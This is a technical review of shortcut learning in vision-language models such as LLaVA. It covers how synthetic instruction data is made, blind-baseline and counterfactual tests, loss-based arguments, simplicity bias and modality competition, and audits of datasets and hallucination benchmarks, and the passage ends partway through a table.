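# Shortcut learning from synthetic training data in vision-language models

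## Instruction data, shortcuts and what would count as understanding an image

A vision-language model combines a language model with an image encoder so that it can take pictures and text as input and produce text. Developers use instruction data to teach these models to answer questions about pictures. Instruction data is a large set of examples, each containing an image, a question and an answer. Other models write much of the text in these examples, and programs generate more of it from templates. Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns a regularity in its training data that gives the right answer without the skill the examples were meant to teach. Critics of synthetic instruction data worry that models trained on it score well on questions about pictures while making little use of the pictures.

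### The parts of the model and its training

LLaVA is an open model simple enough to use as an example. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from three parts (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, which are lists of numbers describing what is where. For this they used CLIP, a network that had already learned to match pictures with captions. A connector, which in LLaVA is just one matrix of weights, converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted picture and the question as one sequence and writes an answer.

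Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned pictures, so that the language model could use the image features. Then they unfroze the language model and trained it together with the connector on 158,000 instruction examples. In both stages, the model improves its training score by giving more probability to the words of the reference answer, regardless of what information it uses to do so. The language model has already learned a lot from text, including the usual colour of bananas, while the connector starts untrained.

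### Three ways of making synthetic data

Definitions of "synthetic" vary. *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, includes data that algorithms or models only verified or curated. A narrower definition is more useful for studying shortcuts, one that covers only examples whose text, image or answer options came from a model, template or simulator.

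LLaVA's own data came from a text-only language model. Liu and colleagues took photographs from COCO, a human-annotated collection, and gave GPT-4 the captions and a list of object boxes with their coordinates, but not the photographs themselves. One caption mentions people trying to fit their luggage in an SUV. From such captions GPT-4 wrote a question about the type of vehicle (a black SUV) and another about the challenge the people face (fitting the luggage in). Anything in the dialogue that the captions and boxes did not supply had to come from what GPT-4 had learned about how such scenes usually look, and some of it was wrong. *To See is to Believe* (2023) prints examples of incorrect question-and-answer pairs from the LLaVA data and replaces them with pairs written by GPT-4V, which does take images.

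Later pipelines also generate the image. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a question, an answer and an image description, then used an image generator to produce the image from that description. GPT-4o also graded the results, and for one source dataset it rejected about 81% of the examples with generated images.

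Templates need no language model. A program fills in their blanks using a scene that someone has annotated or a simulator has laid out. For example, if a scene contains two chairs, the program can turn "How many ___ are in the room?" into a question about chairs with the answer "2". *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses VSI-Train-10k in its experiments, a training set of 10,000 questions made from the templates of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about video. The answers are as reliable as the annotations. But the scenes and templates determine how often each answer appears, and over half of VSI-Bench's counting answers are "2".

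The remaining method uses a model to write only part of an example. In a multiple-choice question, the image, the question and the right answer may all come from people, while a model writes the wrong options, called distractors. Suppose the question asks what a man at a bus stop is holding, and the right answer is "a folded newspaper". A model might write "an umbrella", "a briefcase" and "a phone" as the distractors. Only the right answer has an adjective, and if this happens often enough, a model in training can learn to pick the option that is worded differently. Older datasets made their wrong options in other ways. *VQA* (2015), which introduced the best-known set of questions about photographs, mixed people's plausible guesses with the most popular answers in the dataset and correct answers to unrelated questions.

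### Shortcuts, and how to measure them

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. At least three rules therefore work, since the network could use shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or location. The network used location, but a test set from the same source cannot reveal this because all three rules succeed on it. When the experimenters moved the shapes, the network did no better than guessing.

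In one real case, a pneumonia detector learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and to factor in how common pneumonia was there. The token is a spurious feature, meaning something in the image or text that tends to appear with an answer in the data but does not make that answer true. Grass in photographs of cows is another example.

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule a network learns. The word "shortcut" is most useful when it refers only to the opportunity, meaning a pattern in the data that predicts the right answer without requiring the ability the task is meant to teach or test. A model may or may not learn to use that pattern.

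Brown and colleagues divide shortcuts in questions about images by origin. A knowledge-based shortcut comes from knowledge already in the language model. For example, knowing the typical height of a refrigerator is enough to give a decent answer to "How tall is the refrigerator?" A statistical shortcut comes from regularities in a dataset's own questions and answers. CV-Bench, another test built from templates, asks which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of 42, a pattern that general knowledge could not reveal. The distinction matters when deciding whether synthetic instruction data is to blame for a shortcut, because that data can teach a statistical shortcut, whereas the height of refrigerators was already in the language model.

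The usual method is to compare a model's score with the image or video to its blind score, which is its score without them. The difference is the vision-blind gap. LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, scores 36.7 on VSI-Bench with the video and 25.9 without it, a gap of 10.8. This method misses shortcuts within the image. Withholding a photograph of a cow also removes the grass around it, so a model that relies entirely on the grass will still show a large gap.

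### The same trouble with human questions

These shortcuts did not begin with synthetic data. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), a model that ignored the pictures answered 17.15% of questions correctly on an early dataset, against 19.43% for the best model that used them. People guessing without the pictures got only 7.86%, so common sense can hardly explain the blind model's score. It had presumably learned the answer patterns of that dataset. On the much larger VQA dataset, adding the image raised a model's accuracy by about 7 points, from 50.39% for a question-only version to 57.75%, while it raised people's accuracy by about 42 points, from 40.81% to 83.30%.

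*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed that many questions in the VQA dataset could be answered correctly without looking at the image. "Tennis" was right for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "yes" was right for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a", because the people writing the questions could see the picture and seldom asked about things that were not in it. The paper introduced VQA v2, which pairs a question with two similar photographs that give it different answers. (*Yin and Yang* (2015) had done this for yes/no questions with clipart scenes, which people could edit.) Workers chose the second photograph from 24 near neighbours of the original, but found no suitable one for 22% of the questions. Models trained on the old data did worse on the balanced set. The question-only model fell from 48.21% to 41.40%, and MCB, the winner of the 2016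 VQA challenge, fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. Retraining MCB on a balanced set of the original size recovered about two of the six points it had lost.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built VQA-CP by re-dividing the questions so that the common answers to each type differ between training and test. For "What color" questions, "white" and "red" are frequent answers in training, but "black" dominates the test set. On the second version, the question-only model dropped from 43.01% to 15.95% and MCB from 59.71% to 36.33%. MCB had the image throughout, so its drop is good evidence that it had learned to rely on the common training answers. The test is harsh, though, because anyone unsure of a colour in a murky photograph would fall back on the usual answer, which VQA-CP makes likely to be wrong. MCB still scored more than twice as high as the question-only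 model, which it could not have done by ignoring the picture.

People wrote every question in VQA, VQA v2 and VQA-CP, so human-written datasets can also be full of shortcuts. The open question is whether machine-written questions contain more shortcuts, or different ones.

### A testable meaning for "understanding"

One usable definition of understanding an image is based on behaviour. A model understands an image if its answer changes when the relevant part of the image changes, and stays the same when irrelevant parts or the wording of the question change.

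Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, tested both kinds of image change by erasing objects from photographs with an inpainting network. If the question is about the colour of a surfboard, erasing a person should not change the answer. Across three models, such irrelevant erasures changed 6.5% to 17.9% of answers. If the question asks for a count, erasing one of the counted objects should lower the answer by one, but in 78% to 81% of cases it did not. This range slightly overstates the failure because it includes the 21% to 25% of cases in which a wrong answer became right after the edit. As an example of sensitivity to wording, they cite a model that answered "yes" to "Is it safe to turn left?" and "no" to "Can one safely turn left?".

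A recent audit of chest X-ray models shows that both halves of the definition are necessary. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept a yes-or-no question about a finding fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. They measured how often the models' correct answers changed after each kind of swap, then subtracted the same-answer rate from the opposite-answer rate.

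| Model | Changed, opposite answer | Changed, same answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | about 31 points |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | about 1 point |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answers "yes" to every question about whether a finding is present, so it is right on 59.7% of them. Mistral-Small sometimes changes its answer when given a new X-ray, but the changes are almost unrelated to what the X-ray shows.

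Researchers can tighten the standard or make it finer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) gives credit only if a model is right on every one of a set of small variations around an example. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) blurs the region the question asks about and measures how far the model's probabilities move, even where the answer stays put:

KL( f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x_σ, q) )

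Here x is the image, q is the question, x_σ is the image with that region blurred, and f gives the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different.

The behavioural definition is incomplete. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) count it as ignorance when a relevant change in the image fails to update the answer, but they grant that an unchanged answer can be justified if enough evidence remains. A blurred bus, for example, is still fairly obviously a bus. Someone also has to decide which part of the image is relevant. Swapping one X-ray for another changes far more than the finding, so a model that tracks a marker associated with the disease would pass. The definition also doesn't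 address whether anything inside the model resembles human understanding.

### Three claims, and the difference between "can" and "does"

The case against synthetic instruction data makes three claims: the data contain shortcuts, training on the data teaches models those shortcuts, and the models then use them even when the image is available. Each claim could be true without the next, and each needs its own evidence. Testing the first requires examining the data, testing the second requires comparing models before and after training, and testing the third requires changing the image given to a trained model.

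The most common mistake is to infer a model's behaviour directly from the data. A model that could answer a question without the image may not have answered it that way. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on a text-only task in which a model judges whether a premise supports a hypothesis. On a standard dataset, a model given only the hypothesis reached 70% accuracy, which showed that shortcuts were plentiful, while a model given the full input reached 91%. They then collected examples in which shortcuts were likely and rewrote only the premise so that the correct label changed. A model relying on the hypothesis alone would have kept the old label. The full-input model usually switched, and its new label was correct in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42% for the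 sixth, from neutral to supported. The model had therefore learned to use the premise even though its training data contained many shortcuts.

That result does not generalise as far as the title suggests. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) found that models with the full input may still rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data. A model can also use an image without relating it to the text. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) tested for this on seven classification tasks by removing from each model's predictions everything that depended on combining image and text. This left only the sum of a separate contribution from each, yet in many cases accuracy hardly fell.

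The X-ray audit illustrates the difference between whether a model can answer questions without the image and whether it does. In 452 of the audit's questions, the finding is always present, and a language model that received no X-rays scored 91.8% on them, 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B with the X-rays. Judged by that blind score, the questions are a very poor test of whether a model uses the image. Yet on a larger pool that includes them, Gemma-4-26B changed more than half of its correct answers when Lotfinia and colleagues showed it an X-ray with the opposite label.

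A low blind score can mislead in the other direction. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) reports that giving a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, raised its accuracy from 70.10% to 74.6%. The ordinary blind test had missed this shortcut because it depends on part of the withheld input. In an image, that part might be a patch of green behind a cow.

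## Why training can favour the shortcut

A dataset can contain shortcuts that a model never learns. Training can favour a shortcut partly because, when the text already predicts the answer, using the image can improve the training score only a little. The other reasons concern how networks learn and are less certain.

### How much the image can lower the loss

Instruction tuning adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the reference answers. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, write the loss for one example as

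L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | v, t, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here v is the image, t is the question, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reference answer. The model assigns a probability to each correct token, given v, t and the earlier tokens of the answer. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one with probability 0.5 adds 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Averaged over the data, the loss has a floor that no model can get below:

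H(Y|T,V) = H(Y|T) − I(Y;V|T)

The left side is the uncertainty about the answer Y that remains for someone who has the question T and the image V and knows every pattern in the data. It is rarely zero for written answers, because a correct description can be worded in many ways. H(Y|T) is the uncertainty that remains with the question alone, which is also the lowest loss a blind model can reach. The last term, I(Y;V|T), is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which the image reduces the uncertainty of someone who already has the question. *VisNec* (Dong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for single examples by subtracting the loss with the image from the loss without it.

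A model that already uses the text perfectly can lower its loss by at most I(Y;V|T) when it starts using the image. This cannot exceed H(Y|T), so the better the text predicts the answer, the less the model can gain from the image.

Suppose a dataset contains only yes-or-no questions, the image always settles the answer, and the wording gives no clue. If "yes" is right 90% of the time, the best a blind model can do is to give "yes" a probability of 0.9 every time. Its average loss is then

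−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats

On the unbalanced data, a model that ignores the image can reach a loss of 0.325 nats. Perfect vision would reduce the loss to zero, so the image can lower it by at most 0.325 nats. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, the loss without the image would be 0.693 nats, and perfect vision would remove all of it. A model that starts by giving each answer even odds can make more than half of its total improvement on the unbalanced data (0.368 of 0.693 nats) just by learning to favour "yes". The original VQA dataset has a similar imbalance. "Yes" was right for 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a", so the image could lower the loss on them by at most 0.386 nats.

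The imbalance also slows learning. Suppose a simple logistic regression has a constant term and one visual feature, which is +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". The gradient on the visual feature determines how fast its weight grows. Once the constant term matches the answer frequencies, this gradient starts at 0.18 on the unbalanced data and 0.5 on the balanced data.

In longer answers, the image matters for only some of the words. If the reference answer is "The surfer is riding a wave", a model needs the image to predict "surfer". But during training it receives the correct earlier words when it predicts each later one, so it can easily guess "wave" from "The surfer is riding a" without using the image.

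The way developers make synthetic data can lower the image term further. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's questions and answers from captions and object boxes, so the photograph provides no information about an answer beyond what those captions and boxes contained. When GPT-4 added a detail because it was typical of such scenes, a model can use knowledge of typical scenes to predict that detail, and the photograph doesn't help.

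Zhou and colleagues changed the loss to train the model to predict the question from the image, as well as the answer. This raises the maximum information the image can contribute from I(Y;V|T) to I(T;V) + I(Y;V|T), where I(T;V) is the information the image provides about the question. They left out stock phrases, which a model could learn without the image. To measure the effect, they compared the log-probability of the answer given the real image with that given random noise, and the difference grew by a relative 9%. Captioning scores improved by up to 17.6%, but scores on general visual questions improved by only 0.2% to 1.5%. They attribute some of the captioning gain to reduced overfitting, so better use of the image may explain only part of it.

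### A preference for simple features

The floor on the loss is the loss of the best possible model, but training may produce a different one. In the toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, the network used location although shape would have worked as well.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets to study this preference in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. A feature on which one class lies to the left and the other to the right needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four. One of their datasets had a single simple feature and 49 five-band features, each sufficient to predict the label on its own. To find out which features the networks used, they shuffled a feature's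 values across examples so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling all 49 banded features changed none of the predictions, while shuffling the simple one lowered accuracy to chance. When they removed the simple feature, the networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy.

They found the same with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit stacked with a photograph, and a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when classifying only the photographs.

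In both of these experiments the simple feature was a perfect predictor, so the networks could ignore the others without increasing their training loss. Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature noisy, so that it predicted only 95% of labels, while each of the banded features (now with seven bands) still predicted all of them. The networks again relied only on the simple feature, and their test accuracy was about 95%. This result counts against the expectation that the remaining loss will make a model learn the harder feature. The networks got over 98% of the training examples right, presumably by memorising many of the exceptions. Instruction tuning gives a model less opportunity to memorise, because it often sees each example only once, as in the training runs by Dong and colleagues.

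Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem, but for a much narrower case. The network has one hidden layer, fixed output weights and small random starting values. The data contain one simple feature, one three-band feature and many inputs of pure noise. After training, the weight on the simple feature is roughly √d times the weight on the banded one, where d is the number of inputs, and the banded weight has barely changed from its starting value. The simple feature predicts perfectly here, so the theorem does not cover the noisy experiment. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide a definition and a proof, again for one hidden layer.

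A vision-language model has many layers, and most of its weights come from earlier training, which changes what counts as simple. The language model can already answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana, whereas the connector has to learn to pass on the colour from the image. But the image encoder may already have turned a complicated pattern of pixels into a feature that is easy to use. Simplicity bias alone therefore does not determine whether the model will rely more on the text or the image.

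### Competition between image and text

Another theoretical study, *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), analyses a network with two kinds of input, or modalities, such as images and text. The network has a separate one-layer encoder for each modality and adds their outputs to choose among K classes. In nearly every example, either modality alone is enough to identify the class.

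They proved that a network with only one modality learns it well. When both modalities train together, the network still fits all the training data, but for each class usually only one encoder learns the feature it needs. The reason lies in how learning speeds up. If Γ measures how strongly an encoder responds to a class's feature, then early in training each step changes it roughly as follows:

Γ(next) ≈ Γ + η·A·Γ^(q−1)

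η is the learning rate, A is roughly constant, and q is at least 3, so doubling Γ makes the next step at least four times as large. Take the case where q is 3, and suppose one encoder starts at 0.011 and the other at 0.010, each growing at a rate equal to its square. When the first reaches 1, the second is only at about 0.1, so a 10% lead has become a tenfold one. By then the leading encoder has begun to fit the training examples, and as the errors shrink, so does the gradient that would have trained the other.

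The strength of each modality's signal and the random starting weights both affect which encoder gets ahead. A much stronger signal makes a lead more likely, but the encoder for the weaker modality always has some chance, so the theorem doesn't imply that text must beat images. Its guarantee is also weaker than the accompanying discussion suggests. It shows only that the encoder that falls behind, tested alone, has an error rate of at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Huang and colleagues describe this as almost random guessing, but with ten classes, an encoder that failed on only one class would have an error rate of 10%, compared with 90% for random guessing. Their experiment on classifying items from pictures and text gives more direct evidence that an encoder can fall behind. After joint training, the image encoder scored zero on some classes, including "fabric", that an image-only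 network could partly recognise.

This network differs greatly from LLaVA. It starts from random weights, and Huang and colleagues exclude vision-language systems with pretrained encoders from the scope of their work. They suggest that their results help explain why pretraining improves multimodal models, since it gives each modality good features in advance. The network also keeps the modalities apart until the final sum, whereas LLaVA's language model processes image and question together from its first layer. The assumption that either input is enough also rarely holds for visual questions. Neither the question "Is there a dog?" nor a photograph of a dog determines the answer by itself, and a network that only adds up separate contributions cannot represent the match between them. *V-GIFT* (2026) nevertheless hypothesizes that modalities compete during instruction tuning.

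Linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear step between layers, are simple enough for exact calculation. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, show that with one layer and uncorrelated inputs, the network learns each input independently of the others. With two layers, the inputs affect one another's learning, and the network picks up different patterns at sharply different times. The formula they use implies that a pattern reaches half its final weight at time

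t = (τ / 2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

where s is the strength of the pattern's correlation with the answer, a₀ is its small starting weight and τ sets the time scale. Doubling the strength roughly halves the wait.

A linear network can go through a phase in which it uses only one of two modalities if they pass through separate layers before being combined. This phase lasts longer when the modalities are combined at a deeper layer, and in networks with more parameters than they need, the bias can become permanent. The network may not learn the more useful modality first. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives a condition on the data under which a network that combines its inputs late first learns the modality that reduces the training loss less. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) links competition between modalities to simplicity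 bias, a tendency of networks to settle on solutions with few independent components. It attributes the loss of a modality to this bias and to neurons that mix features from both inputs.

Kleinman and colleagues found that their deep linear networks eventually recovered from a poor start, but their nonlinear networks sometimes did not. They fed the two halves of each image into separate branches of a network, blurred one half for the first part of training, and then trained on clear images for another 180 epochs (passes through the data). If the blurring had lasted long enough, the units in the last layer responded only to the branch whose input had been clear from the start, and test accuracy fell.

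From this they infer that models trained on text first and given a vision system later fail to encode synergistic information, meaning information available only from both inputs together. That would be a serious problem for nearly every model built like LLaVA. But the experiments used only pairs of images with equal amounts of information, and no text. Complete failure is also hard to reconcile with the results of LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.64% on VQA v2, far above the 41.40% of the older question-only model. Text-first training may still make a model worse at combining the two inputs.

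### Weaker use of the image, or none

The main reply to these worries also follows from the decomposition of the loss. The best blind model's loss exceeds the floor by exactly I(Y;V|T), so when this quantity is positive, some use of the image would lower the loss further. In the logistic regression on 90% "yes" data, the gradient on the visual feature is smaller than on balanced data but still positive, and with enough training the model will answer every question correctly.

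The loss also does not penalise using the image, except where the reference answer is wrong about the picture. An example that the text answers completely does not help a model learn to use the image, but it does not train the model to ignore images elsewhere. A model can learn to rely on the wording for one type of question and on the image for another. On this reasoning, shortcuts in the data should weaken a model's use of the image or slow its development, but not eliminate it.

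The best possible model would use any feature that corrects its errors, but training does not always get close to that model. In the noisy-feature experiment by Shah and colleagues, the networks did not use features that would have corrected their remaining errors. A short training run could also end before a slowly growing visual weight is large enough to affect the model's answers. How often either happens in instruction tuning has to be measured, because none of these theorems covers a language model that can already predict many answers, joined to an image encoder that can already recognise objects.

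## Audits of general instruction data

General instruction sets mix tasks such as naming objects, reading signs and describing scenes, so the image matters far more for answering some examples than others. Dong and colleagues scored the examples in two of these sets, LLaVA-665K and Vision-Flan-186K, by how much the image helped a model predict the answer, then tuned models on the highest-scoring examples. LLaVA-665K, the training data of LLaVA-1.5, mixes human-annotated examples with examples that GPT-4 wrote. The answers in Vision-Flan-186K come from human-labelled academic datasets.

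### Scoring an example's need for the image

The VisNec score of an example, S, is the model's loss on it without the image minus the loss with the image, each averaged over the tokens of the answer. For the first loss, Dong and colleagues run a blind pass, replacing the image's positions in the input with padding and preventing the model from attending to them. The second comes from an ordinary pass through the same model.

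Because the loss is a logarithm, a score of S means that the image multiplies the probability of the answer's tokens by e^S, as a geometric mean. Dong and colleagues give three examples. The lowest, at −1.21, has wrong labels. The answer to "Is it outdoors?" is "Yes", although the picture shows a room with furniture, and another answer places a happy woman on the left of the picture, which has no woman in it. The image reduces the probability of these answers' tokens to about 30% of its value without the image. The second example, at 0.21, asks whether a cow's horn is large or small and what place the picture shows. The image raises the probability by only 23%. The highest, at 3.47, asks for descriptions of regions identified only by their coordinates, which nobody could guess without the image. The image makes the right tokens about 32 times as probable.

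A score near zero can mean that the text was enough, as Dong and colleagues assume, or that the model could not get the answer from the image. In the cow example, a field is a good guess for the place, but nothing in the question indicates the size of the horn. Dong and colleagues also say that geometry problems score higher than tasks that involve reading text in images. The words on a sign are hard to guess from a question, so some of that difference may arise because the model reads poorly. Negative scores are ambiguous too, because an image can raise the loss when the label is wrong or when the model misreads a correctly labelled picture.

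The blind pass adds another uncertainty because blanked-out images are unfamiliar to the model, so its blind loss may be too high. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the error cancels out because they only rank examples against similar ones. That is true only if blanking the images raises the loss by about the same amount for each of those examples. They also discard every example with a score of zero or less, and if blind losses are generally too high, some redundant examples would pass that threshold. They do not report how many examples they discarded this way, so the study does not show what share of either set could do without its images.

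Ranking by the score also favours surprising answers. If "yes" is the right answer to 90% of yes-or-no questions and a model expects this, its loss without the image is 0.105 nats when the answer is "yes" and 2.303 nats when it is "no". If the image always settles the answer, those losses are also the scores. The top 15% would then include every "no" example, and these would make up two thirds of the selection. Selecting this way could weaken a shortcut by removing the imbalance behind it, but it could also create the opposite imbalance.

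### Training on the selected examples

Dong and colleagues sorted the questions into 20 clusters by meaning and took the highest-scoring 15% from each, because a few kinds of task might have dominated a selection based on scores alone. A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model tuned on this part of LLaVA-665K reached 100.2% of the full set's performance, averaged over ten benchmarks. A random 15% gave 94.2%, and selecting the highest scores without clusters gave 97.0%.

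The random result shows that most of LLaVA-665K adds little to these benchmarks, whichever part is kept. The score accounts for the remaining six points, but only when it uses both of its losses. When Dong and colleagues ranked examples by only the blind loss, they got 95.6%, and by only the loss with the image, 94.0%. The selected data did slightly worse than the full set on six of the ten benchmarks, including VQA v2 (78.0 against 79.1), but gains on the other four offset this in the average. The largest gain was on MM-Vet, a test with open-ended answers (32.1 against 30.0).

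The discarded examples may have taught shortcuts, or they may have taught the model nothing new, in which case removing them would save time without changing how it uses images. If they did teach shortcuts, a model tuned on the selected data should have a larger vision-blind gap than one tuned on all the data. Dong and colleagues reported no blind scores for their tuned models, so readers can't check this from their results. Another useful test would be to train on the correctly labelled examples with the lowest scores.

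On Vision-Flan-186K the selected 15% did much better than the full set, with 115.8% of its performance. Dong and colleagues infer that a substantial part of the dataset is harmful. The results on individual benchmarks make that harder to accept:

| Benchmark | Full set | Random 15% | VisNec 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 55.6 | 62.1 | 74.5 |
| TextVQA (text in images) | 38.3 | 38.7 | 51.6 |
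| GQA (objects and their relations) | 46.0 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| VQA v2 (balanced photograph questions) | 69.6 | 66.5 | 65.0 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 85.7 | 83.0 | 82.0 |

The large gains on TextVQA and GQA suggest better use of the image, since both ask about details of the picture. But a model that has stopped relying on the question's wording should also do better on the balanced pairs in VQA v2, and there training on the selected data gave worse results than training on a random sample. On ScienceQA, even the random sample gave a score 6.5 points higher than the full set, which visual necessity cannot explain because the sample was drawn without regard to it.

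Answer format may explain part of the full set's poor showing. *Vision-Flan* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dataset, found that training on it makes a model answer in a few words, as the academic datasets do. Their model scored 38.5 on LLaVA-Bench, which measures how well answers suit human preferences, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 70.7. The full-set baseline of Dong and colleagues also looks weak on MMBench, a multiple-choice test. It scored 53.4, while a 13-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues tuned on 1,000 examples from each of the 187 tasks scored 63.5. The larger model and a different tuning method could account for the gap, but a low baseline inflates any percentage improvement measured against it.

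Examples can make little use of their images even when none of the text is synthetic, as in Vision-Flan. Seven graduate students prepared its tasks and wrote the instructions with two researchers, and the answers came from existing annotations. Dong and colleagues did not compare the scores of human-written and GPT-4-written examples in LLaVA-665K, which would have tested whether machine-written examples make less use of their images.

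### What GPT-4-written examples changed

To test machine-written data, Xu and colleagues tuned a model on 1.66 million Vision-Flan examples and then, in a separate stage, on 1,000 of the examples that GPT-4 had written for LLaVA. The second stage raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 38.5 to 78.3, but MMBench fell from 69.8 to 67.6 and MMMU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, barely changed (34.4 to 34.3). They concluded that the GPT-4 data mainly changed the form of the answers. Using more of it, up to 158,000 examples, lowered the LLaVA-Bench score and did not improve MME, another broad test of visual ability.

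Training on more of the GPT-4 data also made the model say "yes" more often when asked whether an object was in the picture, even when it was not. Because Xu and colleagues varied the amount of training data and tested with the image present, this is evidence for the second and third claims against synthetic data, at least for one very simple shortcut. A likely reason for the extra "yes" answers is that the captions and object boxes given to GPT-4 seldom include what is missing from a photograph. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that traced a bias to positive instructions and added negative examples to make models more robust.

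The experiment does not show that machine authorship was responsible. Human questioners had the same habit in the original VQA dataset. Isolating the effect of authorship would require human-written and machine-written sets of the same size, with the same proportion of "yes" answers.

### The objects models expect to see

Besides a bias towards "yes", which affects every object equally, a model may have learned which objects to expect. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) studied hallucinated objects, which a model mentions although they are not in the picture. Four models, including the original LLaVA, described photographs from COCO, whose annotators label 80 kinds of object. On average, the ten most common kinds made up 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects in a picture, and the thirty most common 67% to 75%. If the hallucinated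 objects had been spread evenly across all 80 kinds, ten kinds would have made up about 12.5%.

Hallucinations also depended on what else was in the photograph. When it contained a dining table, the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables made up 56% to 66% of the hallucinated ones. Li and colleagues built the POPE test to check whether the same thing happens with direct questions. The test has six questions of the form "Is there a ... in the image?" for each of 500 photographs, and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. For the other half, they chose absent objects at random, from the most common objects, or from those that most often appear with the objects in the photograph.

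| Model | Random | Common | Frequent companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| LLaVA | 54.4% | 52.4% | 50.8% |

LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every version, so its accuracy stayed close to the 50% that a constant answer would get. InstructBLIP's results are more informative because its answers varied more. It answered "yes" to 55% of the questions when the absent objects were chosen at random and to 69% when they were likely companions of the objects in the image. The questions about present objects were the same in both versions, so the increase must have come from false "yes" answers about the likely companions.

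Li and colleagues attribute these errors to the instruction data, but their evidence is only correlational. They counted objects in COCO, the source of most of the photographs in the instruction sets, but did not retrain a model on altered data. Chairs and people are also common in captions from earlier training stages and in ordinary text, so a model could have learned to expect them before instruction tuning. The expectation is also sometimes reasonable, since a dark shape beside a dining table probably is a chair.

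They also compared models with different instruction data. InstructBLIP, whose instructions came mostly from public datasets with short answers, hallucinated an object in 3.7% of its captions, compared with 32.7% for LLaVA. LLaVA's captions were over seven times as long, which gave it more opportunities for error. The gap is narrower when measured as the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated, at 2.6% for InstructBLIP and 10.5% for LLaVA. This is consistent with GPT-4's additions having taught LLaVA to hallucinate, but does not establish it, because the models also differ in other ways.

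### Tuning with few images or none

If much of what instruction tuning teaches does not depend on the images, text alone should teach some of it. A result from Xu and colleagues makes this plausible. Their model scored 69.2 on MMBench when they tuned only the language model, 52.4 when they tuned only the connector, and 69.8 when they tuned both. Most of the useful change was therefore in the language model, although it could still have been learning to interpret image features.

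Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *MLAN*, varied the share of text-only examples while keeping the total at 186,000. The text-only examples came from a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, and those with images came from Vision-Flan. All the models had already trained on captioned pictures. Their average scores on five visual benchmarks were:

| Tuning data | 3-billion model | 8-billion model |
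|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| Text only | 47.0 | 52.6 |
| 75% text only | 59.1 | 62.3 |
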